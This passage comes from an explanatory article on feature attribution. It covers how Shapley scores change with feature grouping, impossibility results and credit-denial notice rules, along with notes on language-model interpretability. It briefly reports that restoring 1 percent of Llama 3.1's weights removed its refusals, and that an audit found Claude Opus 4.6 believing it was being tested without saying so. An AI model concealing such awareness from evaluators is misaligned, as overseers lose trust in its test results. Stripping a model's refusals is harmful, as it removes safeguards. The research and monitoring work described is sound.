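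Arora, Acharya and colleagues also applied the method to a model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a language model that learned to refuse some requests during further training. Restoring 1 percent of its weights to their values before that training removed the refusals while preserving its other abilities. This shows that those weights are sufficient as a group, but not how much each one is responsible or whether other sets would work as well.

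### The move away from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team increasingly needs to investigate misbehavior in current models. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

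A newer approach translates internal activity directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

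Tools that turn activations into text remove the need to group features into supernodes, but someone or something still has to choose the level of detail. A description of the Dallas prompt could mention Texas, a Southern state or just a place, and each would group the model's internal activity differently. Training rewards descriptions that allow the activations to be reconstructed accurately, but doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

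## When can an attribution that depends on grouping be trusted?

Whether a reader can trust such an attribution depends on its use. At the relaxed bank, finances score 1 if income and collateral enter as a group, and 2/3 if the analyst scores them separately and adds the results. Both numbers are correct for their calculations, so someone checking the analyst's work can trust either one if the analyst states the grouping. Sarpong and Commey treat baselines the same way, counting dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only possible ones.

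Many readers instead want to predict what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant with all three features may ask whether they would lose the loan without the collateral. They would at the cautious bank but not at the relaxed one, although collateral has a Shapley value of 1/3 at both. The finances group's score can't be used to predict this either, because it is calculated with income and collateral always present or absent together.

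Readers also use attributions to name the cause of a decision. A common test is whether the decision would have been different without the feature. At the relaxed bank, no single feature passes this test for an applicant who has all three, since the other two are enough, but removing any two would change the decision. The analyst's choice of groups therefore limits which causes can appear in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading a score as a fact about the world outside the model. A high score for late payments, for example, does not show that paying late makes people default.

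### Why scores are a poor guide to changes

Suppose a model's probability of approval depends only on income. The probability is 40 percent at the baseline income of $20,000 and 60 percent at the applicant's income of $50,000. Efficiency requires income's score to be 20 percentage points, whether the probability is rising or falling around $50,000.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem. It covers every attribution method that satisfies both efficiency, which they call completeness, and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

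The theorem also makes two assumptions about the features and the models:

- The user asks how the model behaves within some range around the applicant's value, such as incomes within $5,000 of $50,000. The feature must be able to take every value in a wider interval around that range. The baseline must give some probability to the part of the interval outside the range.
- The possible models must include every function that behaves in the proposed way within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

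Suppose the user must use only the scores to decide which of two behaviors a model has, such as rising or falling. For each behavior, take the user's chance of being right for the least favorable model. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by flipping a coin. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. An appendix extends the result to groups of features, so grouping does not avoid the problem.

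The theorem does not cover yes/no features because they have no interval of values, but the two banks show the same difficulty on a small scale.

The theorem concerns the least favorable models, so scores could still be useful for models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responded noticeably to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that examine the model only near the record, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

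These tests use the scores to judge something they were not designed to measure. A positive score for income means that the applicant's income raises the output compared with the baseline, which does not imply that earning more would raise it further. The results still matter because people use scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect.

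They recommend stating the question precisely and running the model to answer it. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. According to their formula, five random runs are enough to detect such an effect with a probability of 92 percent and no false positives. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs.

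Later papers add to this result without overturning it. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that if there is a limit on how fast a model's output changes with its input, the same limit applies to v(S) with marginal filling. Small changes in the input then cause only small changes in Shapley values. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that their own theorem holds even for models with such a limit. Two similar applicants can therefore receive similar scores and still be unable to learn from them what a higher income would do.

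The main theorem of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof, states that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the earlier example with two measures of income, a ranking that reflects each model must change when the lender switches from one measure to the other, while a stable ranking has to leave the two measures tied. Grouping them is one way to report the tie.

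### Is there one right grouping?

Researchers disagree about what to do when scores change with the grouping. Naudot and colleagues argue that each partition defines its own game, in which case several groupings can be informative. At the relaxed bank, for example, a group score of 1 for every pair shows that any two features are enough for a loan, which the individual scores don't show. But an analyst with a stake in the result can choose to publish only the most convenient grouping.

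Others look for a single correct grouping. Miroshnikov and colleagues derive it from dependence in the data, Sivill and Flach from interactions in the model, and Chen and colleagues from the meaning of the features. These criteria can conflict, so a lender may find that no grouping satisfies all three.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a worse payment record should never lower the score for late payments. In one of their examples, a borrower has three payments less than three months late and three more than three months late. A second borrower has six payments more than three months late. The model predicts near-certain default for both, but the summed Shapley value of late payments is 1.25 for the first borrower and only 1.00 for the second. The group Shapley value is about 1 for both. They found a similar reversal in a public credit dataset. When one of a borrower's payments went from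 30 to 60 days late, the summed score for late payments fell, but the total of the Owen values did not.

This is an argument against the summed value, which Lee and colleagues favor. Their case for it is strongest in data markets and weaker for late payments, which a lender can count in several equivalent ways.

An analyst can also avoid the choice by reporting interactions or direct tests instead of a single number for each feature. "Any two of the three are enough" describes the relaxed bank completely, but few models can be described so briefly. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and the size of each interaction still depends on how the analyst fills in absent features. To find the effect of one particular change, a direct test is better than any score because it runs the model on that case.

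### A procedure for checking an attribution

An analyst who does report scores can check how much they depend on the grouping. The table shows the five steps of this check for the applicant with all three features at the relaxed bank.

| Step | Result for "two of three" | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the units, value function and output | The units are income, collateral and clean record. Absent features count as "no", and an output of 1 means a loan. | Units that the analyst should have split or joined beforehand |
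| Compute the group's score and the sum of its members' scores | Finances score 1 as a group and 2/3 as a sum. | Interactions that leave no gap, such as those between two features |
| Repeat with other defensible partitions | Income's Owen value is 1/2 if it shares a group with collateral, and 0 if collateral shares one with the clean record. | Rules that have the same scores under every partition |
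| Remove the group and run the model again | Removing finances ends the loan, but removing any single feature does not. | Effects for other applicants, and errors caused by unrealistic records |
| Report the range and any change of rank | Income's score ranges from 0 to 1/2, and it can rank first or last. | Partitions the analyst did not try |

The steps work best together. Suppose another bank lends to anyone with at least one of the three features. The first feature to enter gets all the credit, so each averages 1/3. If income and collateral form a group, the group and the clean record each enter first half of the time and score 1/2. The cautious bank has the same scores under these and all other partitions, but removing features distinguishes the two banks.

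| | All three | Two of three | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each feature | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Group score of finances | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Loan without income? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loan without income and collateral? | No | No | Yes |

Removing only one feature would not distinguish the last two banks, so the analyst has to test groups as well as single features. But testing a whole group, such as a supernode in a language model, can show that the group matters even if some of its members do nothing.

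The choice of partitions is harder to check. Three features have five partitions, but ten have 115,975, which is too many to report. An analyst could also make a score look stable by trying only partitions that barely change it. This is harder to do if the analyst chooses the partitions before computing any scores and gives a reason for each. Even then, a narrow range of scores shows stability only across the partitions tried, and merging a feature's values into bands can change its score even if the groups stay the same.

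If the analyst merges outcomes, the report should also state the comparison and the prior probabilities of the merged outcomes, which can reverse the direction of the evidence, as in the fever example. If the report gives the probability of the evidence under each outcome, readers can use their own priors, but they can still be misled if the list omits an outcome.

### How this compares with an existing checklist

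Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Researchers using it would state the model and the output, what counts as a feature and how they grouped features, the baseline, and the value function. They would also describe the sampling method, the properties their attribution method satisfies, and the approximation error. Finally, they would run a test on a model with randomized weights or labels, report at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and list known failures that may apply.

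The checklist does not require scores under a different grouping. At the relaxed bank, an analyst could therefore satisfy it by reporting either 1/3 for each feature or 1 for finances and 0 for the clean record. Readers of either report would know which units the analyst had used, but not how much that choice affected the scores.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit model that predicts default from 14 features. They note that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. A group score for the two features would have shown by how much, but they don't include one.

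The checklist covers problems that the five steps miss. Randomizing the model's weights can reveal that the software ignores what the model has learned, which repeating a calculation under several partitions will not. Sarpong and Commey also suggest checking that two methods use the same output, units, value function and baseline, and have small approximation errors, before treating a difference in their scores as a real disagreement.

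### Credit denial notices

The choice of units matters to US lenders because they have to turn scores into reasons they give applicants. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

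Under the interpretation, a lender may choose the reasons by selecting the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of a comparison group, or by another method with substantially similar results. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, this difference equals the marginal Shapley value if the missing values come from the same comparison group. A model with interactions has no fixed number of points for each factor, so the lender has to choose how to divide the score among the factors. The interpretation does not define what counts as a single factor.

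Suppose an applicant with none of the three features applies to the relaxed bank. The bank compares the applicant with someone who has all three, and replaces that person's features with the applicant's one at a time. The second replacement turns approval into denial, so each feature gets −1/3. If income and collateral are grouped as finances, that group gets −1 and the payment record gets 0. The notice could therefore list three reasons or one, depending on the grouping. Grouping collateral with the payment record instead would remove income from the list.

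Listing all three is safer here, because the payment record decides the outcome for applicants who have income or collateral but not both. However, the applicant would not learn from the list that they would have to fix at least two of the problems, and that any two would be enough.

Grouping can also change the list when features don't interact. Suppose a scorecard stores late payments in six monthly columns, each of which takes 2 points off an applicant's score, while four other factors take off 6, 5, 4 and 3 points. A list of the four columns that take off the most points leaves out late payments, although together they take off 12, more than any other factor. A very broad group, such as "credit file", might outrank everything else but give the applicant almost no information.

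A group's name can also be the wrong reason to give in an adverse action notice. In a quiz for lenders, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025) describes a bank that denies credit because the customer's debt-to-income ratio is too high. The correct reason is "excessive obligations in relation to income", while "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is incorrect because it does not accurately describe the principal reason. A lender that groups income with the ratio, as Chen and colleagues do, would need to know which of the two led to the denial before writing the notice.

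Rank matters too when the lender has used a credit score. The law on credit reports requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the statutory definition, which the CFPB quotes in a circular, these factors must be listed in order of importance. Regrouping could change that order, and so the disclosure, even if the factors stayed the same.

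The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew two circulars, one on denial notices for decisions based on complex algorithms and one on the proper use of its sample forms, along with dozens of other documents. According to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its notice and planned to consider reinstating some. The rule and the official interpretation remain, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons.

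In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The title is the US government's current term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

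Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require more. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A full list of the data stays the same however an analyst groups the features, but it does not show which features mattered.

A lender could reduce the risk of omitting a reason by ranking the factors both separately and in the groups it would name to an applicant. If a factor appears on only one list, the lender could rerun the model with that factor improved, alone and together with others. These reruns would have revealed the late payments in the scorecard example, because improving all six columns together recovers 12 points. They would also have shown the applicant at the relaxed bank which combinations of changes lead to a loan.
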